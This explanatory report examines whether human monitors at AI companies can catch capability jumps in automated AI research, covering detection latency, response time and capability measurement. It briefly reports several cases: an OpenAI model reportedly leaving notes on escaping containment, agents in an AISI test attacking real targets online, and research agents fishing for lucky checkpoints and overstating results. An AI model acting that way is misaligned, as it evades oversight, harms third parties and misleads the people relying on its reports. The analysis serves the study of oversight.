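# Can human monitors catch sudden capability jumps in automated AI research?

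## What the monitors watch and what counts as catching a jump

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI agents write the code, run the experiments or choose what to try next. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a code editor and access to a computing cluster, that works through many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. The concern is that if agents help build better models, and those models then do more of the research, a company's AI may improve faster than its staff expect. A capability jump is a change in what the AI can do that is faster than the recent trend predicts. Whether staff who watch for jumps could notice one and act before it matters depends on what they can see, what kind of change they are looking for, and how long each step from the change to the response takes.

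### Who does what

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers generate and rank ideas. They design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. They run it, often across many machines, and watch for signs of failure. Then they analyze the results, which inform the next round of ideas. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 expert workshop, divides the same work by job title. Research scientists choose among hypotheses and allocate computing power, while research engineers write the code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing. AI proved useful for the engineers' work first.

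By late 2026 agents were doing much of that share. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), they write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes agents at the company, which makes the Claude models, handing hours of work to other agents. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an employee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments.

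According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff still make the decisions at the start and end of the research. They choose its aims, pick the ideas and findings that deserve more work, and have the final say on whether a system is scaled up, paused or released. Scaling up means repeating on a large model, at great expense, what worked on a small one.

For example, a researcher might ask in the evening for five variants of a training method. An agent writes the code, launches five small training runs, restarts the two that crash and plots the results. Nobody checks the work overnight. In the morning the researcher reads a summary and picks one variant to try at a larger size. This kind of delegation is growing quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that Anthropic put the share of its AI research that agents complete with only high-level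 supervision at 26% in August 2026. However, agents still fall well short of people on whole research projects, as Owen and Bye found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

### What staff can see

The most direct evidence of a jump is an evaluation score. An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks that staff give to a finished model or to a checkpoint, a copy that engineers save partway through training. Staff get new scores only when they run the tests, but the scores can show a change earlier than most other evidence. Toner and colleagues point out that a model has to be able to do a task before researchers start relying on it for that task, so a benchmark can show a new capability before records of use do. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are becoming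 harder to measure.

A training curve plots a model's error on its training task against the amount of training so far. It updates continuously, and engineers watch it during large runs. Chan and colleagues describe this watching as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. A curve that drops faster than expected is a hint of a jump, but engineers can learn from it only that the model has become better at its training task, not what anyone could do with the model.

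Monitors also watch what the agents do. Ag
ents' logs record the commands they ran, the files they changed and often the reasoning they wrote out, which is a fuller record than any human researcher leaves. Chan and colleagues note that a company can monitor agents continuously, which people would not tolerate. They also note that agents produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people do, and all of it may need review. So software has to review it first. This software is called an automated monitor, while a human monitor is a staff member whose job is to watch measurements or respond to alerts.

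Computing use is a cruder signal but harder to hide. Infrastructure staff can see how many chips are in use, for what kind of job, and under whose account. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends tools that detect agents grossly misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. The same records can also show a more gradual change, since a company that hands more research to agents will spend more of its computing power on running models internally. Security teams also receive alerts about unusual network traffic and about passwords or keys used where they don't belong.

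Companies also watch themselves in less mechanical ways. Anthropic based a risk report in early 2026 on internal research evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Outsiders learn about this monitoring through disclosure that is patchy and voluntary, as Toner and colleagues complain, and that doesn't show who watches what. The natural division would give scores to an evaluation team, curves to the engineers on call, agent logs to safety staff and network alerts to security. A jump could then leave a faint trace in three of these places without being obvious to anyone.

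### Three forms of jump

A step is a jump that appears at once, between two checkpoints or when a model gets new tools or more computing time. It need not involve any training. Toner and colleagues mention models that were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Some of the more bullish experts at the workshop would attribute this to clumsy software around the model, and would expect performance to leap as soon as someone wrote better software. Among released models, the most likely candidate for a step is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that if one plots only public models, one can argue that capability stepped up at Mythos and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

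Mowshowitz thinks the argument fails once one includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which fill in the gaps between the public ones. With those on the chart, progress looks like a slope change, in which the rate of progress rises and the gain builds up over weeks or months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also describes a slope change. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Readers cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A slope change will look like a step to anyone who samples it rarely, for instance only at each public release.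 It also doesn't happen on a single day, so nobody can point to the alert that should have gone off.

The third form is a threshold crossing, when a model reaches a capability level that the company has said in advance requires new safeguards. The underlying score may rise gradually or suddenly, but the company's obligations change all at once. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR went no further than "plausible" even though it had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of unpublished data. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore remain a matter of opinion months later, which makes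 it hard for monitors to raise the alarm when a crossing happens.

### From the change to the response

For a human monitor to be of any use, six things have to follow the change itself.

1. A measurement registers the change. It fails if no test covers the new ability, or if the next test is a month away.
2. A rule flags the measurement, usually because a number has passed a limit.
3. A person notices the flag.
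4. That person diagnoses it, and can tell a real gain from a broken test, a leaked answer key or a lucky run.
5. Someone with the authority to act decides what to do.
6. The action takes effect: the training run stops, the agents lose their permissions, the new safeguards go live.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the first half of this arrangement as passive oversight, in which people stay out of the ongoing work until an anomaly detector alerts them, and then intervene. They add two conditions that bear on the second half. The overseer must understand the system well enough to recognize a failure, and oversight that aims to prevent harm ultimately requires control, meaning a working way to constrain the system, so detecting a jump is not enough.

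A chain with the same structure worked, at least in part, at AISI in July 2026, though the event was a security incident and not a capability jump. During a test of agents' hacking skills, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The team investigated and found that agents had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts containment at roughly one hour after discovery. That hour is the response time, measured from when a responsible person knows of the event until the action takes effect. It excludes the detection latency, which is how long the agents had been acting this way before anyone knew.

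The two have to be kept apart because a company can be very good at one and poor at the other. Detection latency covers the first three links, from the start of a jump until a responsible person knows of it. Response time covers the last three. Against them stands the available time, from the start of the jump until action would come too late. Human monitors catch a jump only if

**detection latency + response time < available time.**

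Suppose that a company runs its full set of evaluations once a week, and a jump occurs the day after a test. The next test starts six days later and takes a day to run and score, and another day passes before someone reads the flag, so detection latency is eight days. Diagnosis takes three more days, because people always suspect first that the test is broken. The decision takes two days and halting the runs takes half a day, which brings the total to thirteen and a half days. If the available time was two weeks, the company has caught the jump with half a day to spare, but if it was ten days, the company has failed even though every step worked and nobody made a mistake.

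Automation can make the inequality harder to satisfy on both sides. Toner and colleagues warn that faster progress leaves people less time to notice, understand and intervene, which shrinks the right-hand side. They also expect automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can readily follow, which would lengthen diagnosis on the left. But Chan and colleagues expect that the agents' detailed logs, and AI tools for reading them, could make oversight quicker and cheaper, though a company gets that benefit only if it uses the time its agents save to monitor them.

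### Six links in a row

The inequality is about time. There is a separate question of whether each link holds at all, and here the arithmetic is unkind. If the links fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them hold is the product of their separate chances. With six links that each work nine times in ten, that is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53.

A company with six links that each work 90% of the time would catch only 53% of jumps. Raising one link to 99% would increase that to just 58%. To catch nine jumps in ten, the company would need every link to work more than 98% of the time. If one link works only half the time, the company can't catch more than half of jumps, however good the other links are.

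The assumption that the links fail independently is strong and, for capability jumps, probably false. A small or unfamiliar jump barely moves the score, barely passes the limit and is hard to diagnose, so several links tend to fail on the same jumps. The chain would catch 90% of jumps if all six links failed on the same tenth of them, and 40% if no two links ever failed on the same jump. The 53% figure lies between those bounds and is not a forecast. Even the 90% figure offers limited reassurance, because the jumps that every link misses may be the strange ones that a company would most want to catch.

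### Hits, misses and false alarms

Scores vary from one test to the next even when the model has not changed, so for both the second and third links, the rule that flags and the person who notices, someone must decide how large a rise counts as a jump. In signal detection theory, reporting a real jump is a hit, failing to report one is a miss, reporting a jump that did not happen is a false alarm, and reporting nothing when there was no jump is a correct rejection.

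Imagine a monitor who reviews 1,000 checkpoints, of which 20 contain a real jump.

| | Jump | No jump |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports a jump | 16 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Monitor stays silent | 4 misses | 931 correct rejections |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The monitor reported a jump at 16 of the 20 checkpoints that had one, a hit rate of 80%. It also reported a jump at 49 of the 980 checkpoints that didn't, a false alarm rate of 5%. Only 16 of its 65 reports were right, about one in four, because checkpoints without a jump are far more common.

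Two quantities lie behind such a table. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell signal from noise. The usual measure is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance along the standard bell curve. For this monitor d′ is about 2.5; an observer who guessed would score zero. The criterion is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting, and its usual measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. Here c is about 0.4, and a positive value means a lean toward silence. (Both formulas assume that noise and signal follow bell curves of equal width, which real benchmark scores may not.)

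If the company tells the same monitor to report jumps more readily, so that the criterion c falls to zero, hits rise to about 18 out of 20 and false alarms rise from 49 to about 105. Someone must then diagnose each of the 56 extra false alarms, and whether two more catches justify that work depends on how much harm a miss would do. The same tradeoff applies to software, because the limit in an alert rule is also a criterion. Changing the criterion cannot give this monitor 18 hits with only 49 false alarms. That requires higher sensitivity, which means less noisy tests, more tests, or an observer who is better at reading them.

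## How fast capability can change and how much time that leaves

Before deciding whether to rely on an operator, engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants calculate something close to the available time. They call it process safety time, the time between a failure and the accident it would cause if nothing intervened. Suppose a valve sticks open and liquid runs into a tank at two cubic meters a minute. If the tank has room for forty more cubic meters, the process safety time is twenty minutes. An operator can prevent the overflow if noticing the problem and closing another valve takes ten minutes, but not if it takes thirty, however careful the operator is. Engineers can calculate the process safety time before the plant opens because it depends on the size of the tank and the flow through the pipe.

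Nobody can calculate how much time monitors would have to catch a capability jump in automated AI research. Forecasts of how fast capability will rise differ by a factor of ten or more, and the company has to decide for itself what level of capability is too high.

### What would count as too late

The company may put a new model into wide internal use before anyone knows what it can do. By the time the evaluation results arrive, agents running on that model may have changed shared code, received passwords and started hundreds of jobs, and withdrawing the model will not undo any of this. To catch a jump before wide use, monitors have only as long as the company keeps the new model apart for testing. They have no time if the jump comes from a new tool given to a model that everyone already uses.

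The model may also help to train its successor. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, mention that an OpenAI model reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment. It is still unclear what the notes contained. But a model with a hidden fault would have far more opportunity to pass it on if it played a large part in building the next model. Monitors would have about one development cycle to catch the fault. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes half a year as a plausible interval between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research, and 0.3 years (about sixteen weeks) for a closed laboratory with short internal cycles.

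Or the model may reach a dangerous ability before the safeguards for it exist. Fist and colleagues contrast computer security, where defenders with early access to a model can patch holes before attackers get it, with biology, where patching in advance looks much harder. The arithmetic is the same as for the tank:

**available time = distance to the dangerous level ÷ rate at which capability rises.**

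### The record so far

The best public measure of how fast AI capability is changing is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

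Thirteen models held the record in turn between September 2024 and June 2026. A new record typically beat the last by about two points, and none was more than 1.7 points above the trend line. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to the November 11 issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That was six points above the trend line extended from June, or about five months of ordinary progress.

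That is by far the largest recent step, though it may be smaller than it looks. Epoch's 90% range for the next record model reached up to 174, so the score is at the very edge of what the old trend allowed, and about one release in twenty should score above that range by chance. Scores also change after release. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, while the November newsletter listed it at 169. If whatever raised that score also raised Fable 5.2's, the step above trend shrinks to about three points. A record score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

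Single benchmarks can move much further than the index. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June 2026, twenty points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) calls it the largest jump the benchmark's owner has recorded between consecutive frontier releases. Anthropic's gain in mathematics was even larger. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the company's models went from under 10% to 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath within months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already at about 75%, and Fable 5 beat the previous record on Epoch's index by less than one point. A company can therefore see a very large jump in its own models while the field as a whole is on trend.

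The company also sees a capability gain before the public does. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, relays an Anthropic post that mentions an internal model scoring 186.3 on the AECI index, against 179.4 for the best public model. A commenter replied that this was roughly on trend. The time available to the company's own monitors began when the internal model did, so public scores are a poor guide to how much of that time has passed.

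### Jumps without a training run

Capability can rise sharply without further training. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions, which raised an existing OpenAI model's accuracy on one test from 18% to 79%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for improving a model after its initial training, including better prompts, tools, fine-tuning that takes little compute, and software that lets a model check its own work. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have.

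Extra computing time has a similar effect. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and, on the same day, a Pro version that uses more computing on each question. The Pro version scores three points higher on Epoch's index, equal to about two and a half months of progress.

When a model's capability jumps because it gets a new tool or a larger computing budget, the jump doesn't appear on any training curve and produces no new checkpoint. So a company that runs evaluations only when engineers save a checkpoint would not test for it. The company would have to retest the existing model after such changes.

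### Were the sudden abilities real?

Developers have had trouble predicting which abilities a larger model will have. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems, based on models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. But the report also describes a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

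*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which larger models had an ability that small ones lacked. The paper called these abilities emergent, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' scores. On multi-digit arithmetic, for instance, models scored near zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

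Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness came from the scoring. Most of the supposed cases used scores that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a task has L steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, then it gets the whole task right with probability p^L. For a task of thirty steps:

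| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

The left column rises smoothly, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same answers with partial credit, most of the jumps disappeared.

Later work supports part of each position. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their training error falls below a certain point, even when measured with a smooth score. The choice of score therefore doesn't explain every jump, and the jumps it does explain aren't necessarily harmless. An agent that completes 29 of the 30 steps in a break-in has not broken in, so a monitor worried about break-ins should care most about the all-or-nothing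 score. A score that counts the steps completed rises earlier, so it can give the monitor more warning.

A new model can also make different kinds of improvements from those of earlier models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments to an existing record, such as shortening the training schedule. Fable added new ideas to a stronger record, which neither older model had managed to improve with its own ideas.

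### When the rate itself rises

The changes described so far reflect progress at roughly the present rate. Automated research could raise that rate if better models speed up the work on their successors. Toner and colleagues note that some observers already see the start of such a feedback loop, while others think the tools are more like spreadsheets replacing paper.

Burtsev's model gives the disagreement a precise form. Capability x grows at the rate

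**dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ.**

Here r is the baseline speed of research, which depends on staff, money and chips. The term f(x) falls as capability rises, because researchers use up the easier discoveries. The term e^Φ is the boost from AI that does research. It depends on what the AI could do a time τ earlier, since an improvement has to pass through evaluation, training and deployment before it speeds up research.

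Whether growth runs away depends on three quantities. The gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity if all of it got through. The fraction χ is how much does get through, after failed experiments and slow reviews. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Improvements compound from one cycle to the next when

**R = χa / σ > 1.**

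R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose a small improvement could make research 6% more productive, half of that gain is realized, and the improvement makes the next one 2% harder. Then R = 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5, and each extra gain produces one 1.5 times as large in the next cycle. If only a quarter is realized, R is 0.75 and the extra gain dies away.

The baseline speed r does not appear in this condition, so speed alone doesn't show whether it is met. A company with R below one can progress very quickly by buying chips and hiring people. A company with R slightly above one may look ordinary, because the extra growth is almost zero close to the boundary. Staff who watch only the slope of a benchmark chart could therefore learn that the loop has become self-sustaining long after it did. Burtsev proposes that they estimate the gain and the hardening rate directly, over successive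 development cycles.

However much effort a company adds, the delay τ prevents an extra gain from growing faster than ln(R)/τ. If R is 1.5, the gain takes at least ten months to double with a delay of half a year, or at least six months with a delay of sixteen weeks.

Burtsev runs the model from today's capability to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, and on to a much higher level, artificial superintelligence. Without feedback, superintelligence comes 72 years after AGI. When R peaks just above one, the gap is 12 years. In the strongest case it is 0.45 years, which is shorter than the half-year delay before improvements speed up research, so a company would reach superintelligence before the improvements that made up AGI had sped up its research. As Burtsev says, these are illustrations rather than forecasts,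 since nobody has measured a or σ. The 72-year figure also depends partly on the curve chosen for f(x), which makes progress very slow near the top. A gentler curve would reduce the contrast with 0.45 years.

GovAI expects that an intelligence explosion would compress years of progress at the present pace into months or less, because only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. At three years of progress per year, Epoch's index would rise 42 points a year, and a rise as large as November's step would take about seven weeks. At ten years of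 progress per year, it would take sixteen days.

Fist and colleagues go further in their most worrying case, in which jumps like the one Claude Mythos brought in computer security happen every week or even every day. If each jump added six points to the index, a year of weekly jumps would equal 22 years of progress at the current rate, and a year of daily jumps would equal more than 150. Both are well beyond what Davidson and Houlden consider likely, though jumps that each occur in a different field might not raise a general index that much.

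Lermen (2026) collects forecasts from inside AI companies of when AI research might become fully automated. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year at 60%. Both work for companies that are trying to build this. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found no agreement on whether recursive improvement will happen or how fast it would go. Many rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion.

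### Reasons to expect slower change

Copies of an AI researcher still need chips to run their experiments. Burtsev adds this limit in a separate calculation, which assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of AGI and that capacity grows by about a quarter each year. A company that reached AGI with eight times the computing power AGI needs would still have to wait about ten years for the rest, which would turn the 0.45-year transition into a slow one. But AI computing capacity has recently grown much faster than a quarter a year, and if it doubled every year, the wait would be under four years. The 100-fold requirement is also a guess, and better algorithms might reduce it.

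Some work also has to happen in order. Researchers can't analyze a training run before it finishes, and having more agents wait for the result doesn't make it arrive sooner. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concludes that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after companies have automated their research.

Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much research can speed up. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. If automation cut the time for 90% of research to zero, research as a whole would be only ten times as fast. In August 2026, Anthropic left 26% of its research largely to agents. If that share had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research there would have been about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect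 could well be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people supervise closely. The share left largely to agents had also risen quickly, from only 1% five months earlier.

Fist and colleagues point out that progress could also slow if data runs short, or if gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, don't carry over to messier tasks. Full automation might only keep the present trend going as each discovery gets harder to make.

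The most direct evidence for slower change comes from InnovationEval, Epoch's test of whether agents can do a whole research project. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper in which human researchers introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) and no internet access. Its score was its technique's improvement over the baseline, divided by SDPO's improvement.

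Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human-made gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at equal running time. Even that appears to have come from copying older methods. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and both write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best with a partial reconstruction, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up. So agents struggle both to come up with good ideas and to implement them.

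InnovationEval so far consists of one task built from one paper. It is good evidence that agents could not replace researchers in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about 2027, because Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. There is little broader evidence. METR (2026) finds it hard to tell how much AI has sped up the search for better algorithms, partly because most benchmarks of AI research either have no human score for comparison or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. In August, Fist and colleagues found that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a faster trend since Mythos, but Epoch's did not. The November step came after their analysis, but one step is not enough to settle whether the trend has changed. Progress may still be gradual, but a company would be unwise to plan only for that.

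### Available time in three cases

The table below turns these rates into deadlines. Gradual progress means the current 14 points a year on Epoch's index. Accelerated progress means three years' worth of progress in one year, and explosive progress means ten. Davidson and Houlden give probabilities for both of these levels. The first two development cycles are Burtsev's, and the one-month cycle is a guess at what explosive progress would require. Two more assumptions are arbitrary: the company tests each new model for a twelfth of the cycle before giving it to staff, and the jump begins when the best model is 3.5 points below a dangerous ability.

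| | Gradual | Accelerated | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points per year | 14 | 42 | 140 |
| Development cycle | 6 months | 16 weeks | 1 month |
| **Available time before:** | | | |
| wide internal use | 15 days | 9 days | 2–3 days |
| a successor is finished | 6 months | 16 weeks | 1 month |
| a dangerous ability | 3 months | 1 month | 9 days |

The company in the earlier example, which tests weekly and needs thirteen and a half days from jump to action, would meet every deadline in the gradual column. With accelerated progress, it would act too late to prevent wide internal use, and with explosive progress, it would meet only the deadline for the successor. If safeguards took three months to build, explosive progress would require the company to start on them when its best model was 35 points below the dangerous level. That is nearly the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September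 2024 and Fable 5.2.

The deadlines for a dangerous ability assume a slope change. A six-point step like November's would cover the 3.5 points at once in any of the three columns, leaving no time.

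## Measuring capability inside an AI company

The time available to respond starts running when a capability jump begins, but nobody at the company can respond until some measurement changes. In a chemical plant, a float in a tank follows the liquid level within seconds. An AI company relies on occasional tests, records of how much work its agents do, and estimates of research speed. Any of these can lag weeks or months behind the change it is supposed to show.

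### Tests, activity and speed

Capability tests measure what a model can do under set conditions. The simplest measure is a score on a single benchmark. METR's time horizon converts such scores into hours of human working time. Testers time skilled people on each task and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve of the model's success against the human time and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon will usually manage a task that takes a person twenty minutes and usually fail at one that takes two days. According to Anthropic, the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven.

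Activity measures track what agents and staff do, such as the share of tasks that agents complete, the hours they run, and the number of experiments each researcher starts. The company's computer systems already record much of this, so the numbers can update daily without anyone running a test.

Measures of research speed come closest to capturing what people worry about, which is how fast the company's AI is improving. One of them is compute efficiency, or how much less computing power the company needs to reach the same score as a year ago. Chan and colleagues point out that efficiency figures don't show what caused the saving, which could be better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. The figures can also hide a limit on performance, since reaching 50% on a benchmark might take less computing power every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. Companies can also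 ask staff how much AI speeds them up, or run controlled trials in which people do some tasks with AI and some without.

### How a capability index works

Models eventually become too capable for any single benchmark to measure, so a company that wants one long record of capability has to combine many benchmarks. Epoch's index does this by modeling each score as a function of three unknowns: the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α.

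**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise around that point, and it is steep when all the tasks are about equally hard. Examiners use similar curves to compare students who took different exams. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the table of known scores, which has many gaps. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, as with temperature, so Epoch fixes them by assigning set values to two reference models.

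The table shows what a rise from 168 to 174, about the size of November's step, would look like on four invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Score at 168 | Score at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 130 | 0.1 | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| Well matched | 165 | 0.1 | 57% | 71% |
| Well matched, steep | 165 | 0.2 | 65% | 86% |
| Too hard | 210 | 0.1 | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Staff who watched only the easy benchmark or only the hard one would see a change of about one percentage point and probably ignore it. An index is therefore only as sensitive as its benchmarks near the best model's level. Because the computer fits all the values together, a new result for one model can also change the index scores of other models, even after their release.

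An index also averages over many skills, so it can miss a gain in the one that matters. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But it scored 62.8% on CoBench, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. In this Anthropic test, a model has to find the root cause of problems that came up in the company's own work and that staff have already solved. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic didn't give the model a broad range of general skills. CoBench is more relevant than the index for someone watching automated research, but it isn't precise. Mythos 5 scored more than four points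 below the older Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview solved reliably.

### What OpenAI counts

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025.

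Agent effort per human workday more than tripled over the summer, but that doesn't mean capability did. An agent that works for eight hours without making progress adds as much to the total as one that solves a problem in that time. OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, which would allow more experiments even with the same agents. Some of the extra work may matter little. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, the company's staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, which included making nice-to-have dashboards. Activity can also fall when capability has not. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and within a week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analyzed fell by 59%.

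The success rate on real work comes closer to measuring capability. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The success rates also leave out tasks the classifier could not judge. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they respond to a better model by giving it harder work, the success rate may barely move during a real jump, and grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this.

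The intervention rate may be more useful to a human monitor, if somebody checks a sample of the work. A sudden fall in the rate could mean that agents no longer need steering, or that researchers have stopped reviewing the agents' work.

### From 1% to 26% in five months

GovAI notes that the share of Anthropic's research that agents complete with only high-level supervision rose much more sharply. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this share as a gauge of how much AI research is done by AI.

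IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured how much of its internal AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works alone. The 26% in the title is the share at level 4, where AI does most of the task from a high-level request and people only supervise.

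Better models must explain part of the rise. The February risk report covered models no more capable than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came next, and in its later report Anthropic treats the jump in capability between the two as unusually large.

Adoption could explain part of it. Staff may take months to trust a model with work it could already do, and then hand over a lot of it at once. In September 2025, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, could not say whether the company's business customers were automating more because the models had new abilities or because people had become more comfortable with them (Claims Journal, 2025).

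The measure may account for the rest, because it counts only the tasks above a cutoff. Suppose tasks follow a bell curve from little automation to a lot, and the whole curve moves by the same amount every month. If the share above the cutoff is 1% at the start and 26% after five months, the monthly readings are 1%, 2%, 5%, 9%, 16% and 26%. The share rises faster each month even though progress is steady. Five more months at the same pace would bring it to 85%.

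If a new version of Claude grades by different standards, the share could change even though the research stays the same. The wording also matters. In the 2025 survey, most Anthropic employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work. The upper end of that range is far above the 1% that the later method gives for early 2026, although full delegation sounds like the stricter condition.

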